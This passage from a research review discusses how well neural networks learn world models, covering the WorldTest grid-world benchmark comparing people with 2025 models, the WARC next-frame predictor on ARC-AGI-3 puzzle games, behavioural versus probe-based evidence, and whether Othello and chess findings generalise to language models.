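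A newly built environment reduces this risk, and its rules provide exact answers. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-phase test called WorldTest. In the first phase, a person or model explores an unfamiliar environment with no goal or reward, and can reset it at any time. In the second phase, the person or model attempts a task in a changed version of the environment, and only performance on that task counts.

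They built 43 grid worlds, each with three tasks:

- Predict a hidden part of the final frame, choosing from six options.
- Notice when one of the world's rules has changed.
- Reach a given arrangement of the grid, without resetting.

The researchers tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People outscored all five models in every world and on every type of task. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of about 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt.

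People also explored differently from the models. About 12.5% of their distinct actions were resets, and another 12.5% were waiting. The two together came to less than 7% for every model, and Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. Warrier and colleagues suspect that people used resets to repeat an experiment with one thing changed, but they haven't shown that this caused people's higher scores.

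A low score could therefore come from poor exploration, from failing to work out the rules, or from failing to use them. A high score doesn't always require a world model. An agent acting at random reached the goal of the planning task within 1,000 steps about 40% of the time on average, and every time in nine of the worlds.

In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) separate learning from exploration by training their network on recordings of people playing games. The network, WARC, is a small next-frame predictor, not a general-purpose model. They first trained it on other games, then updated its weights after every step of a new one. The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games with no instructions.

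Repeating the last frame gets 98.8% of the cells right, so the researchers scored only the cells that a rule had changed. They used the game programs to identify 69 such rules, for example that a certain tile rotates any piece placed on it. WARC predicted 69.1% of the changed cells correctly, compared with 18.4% without the updates. Its accuracy reached 80% and stayed there for about four in five rules, and for half of all the rules it reached that level within about 80 occurrences.

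After adapting to one recording, WARC also predicted the effects of actions that it hadn't seen there, so memorising the recording can't explain all of its results. Once a rule had occurred 10 to 19 times, its accuracy on these unseen actions was about 80% for key presses and 70% for clicks. But it often overgeneralised. After learning how an object moves, it would predict that the object passes through the first wall it meets.

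These games give good evidence about whether a model has learned the transition rules, but little about its internal representations. A frame shows nearly the whole state and WARC's task is to predict the next frame, so a probe that found the board in the model's last layer would mostly repeat the model's output. The results for general-purpose models in new environments also go out of date quickly. Onoda and colleagues cite an NVIDIA report from August 2026 of an agent system reaching 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so the gap between people and models may now be considerably smaller than it was with the models of 2025.

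### When only behaviour is visible

Companies often let outsiders query a model without giving them its weights. These outsiders can build an environment with perfectly known rules, but they can't train a probe or edit an activation, so they have only behavioural evidence. GPT-4 might represent the seats well internally despite its score of 0.21, as the random-walk taxi network had a fairly accurate map despite its low compression score, but outsiders can't check.

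Success is also ambiguous, because a model that reasons in writing can record the state in its text instead of tracking it internally. In Xu and colleagues' test, each model could use up to 128,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer, enough to write out the grid after every event.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) examines how written reasoning affects Qwen3-8B, an open-weights model, when it acts as an agent that moves files. The model was given pairs of histories that differed in whether files were locked. When the researchers gave it the reasoning from the other history in a pair, its choice of files to move depended strongly on that reasoning, even where it contradicted the history. Editing only the explicit statements about locks shifted the internal readout of the lock but changed the agent's move in only one pair, so either measurement alone would have given a misleading picture of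 the edit's effect.

### Do findings from clean domains carry over?

A sceptic could object that researchers chose board games and street maps for convenience. Othello has a fixed set of states and exact rules, and the networks trained on it learn nothing else. A language model has to cover many subjects, most of which have no exact rules, and it can often predict the next word without knowing the whole situation. Networks may represent the complete state of their world only when that world is small and closed, in which case a successful Othello experiment would be weak evidence about models trained on prose.

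The Othello results give this objection some support. The network trained on championship games did far worse on compression than the one trained on random games, and Nanda and colleagues' methods worked poorly on it. Extending a finding to novels is risky if it can fail when the same game is played to win. Extending it to a general-purpose model can also fail. For example, replacing GPT-OSS-20B's activations at one layer did not change its moves in a grid world.

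Other cases count against the objection. Karvonen's chess networks learned from human games and still formed internal boards that he could edit, so the trouble with championship Othello may have been the small amount of data. T5 learned to track entities largely from ordinary text. The swapping experiment also showed, as the Othello work had, that a network can undo an edit if it still has access to the original history.

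Defenders of clean test beds can also reply that, even if no finding carries over, these domains are useful for calibrating methods, since a method that gives wrong answers when the truth is known shouldn't be trusted when it's unknown. For example, Sutter and colleagues' test on language models with random weights showed that success with a very flexible map is poor evidence in any model. Results from the taxi network gave similar reason for caution about low compression scores.

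Calibration works better for rejecting tools than for approving them. Linear probes gave convincing results for the disc colours in Othello, but their results for city locations are much harder to interpret because word statistics already contain a rough map. A method's record in one domain therefore doesn't tell us how often it will mislead in another. Tools meant for prose are probably better calibrated in a text world such as TextWorld than in a board game, because a text world uses ordinary words and still has a simulator to supply the answers.
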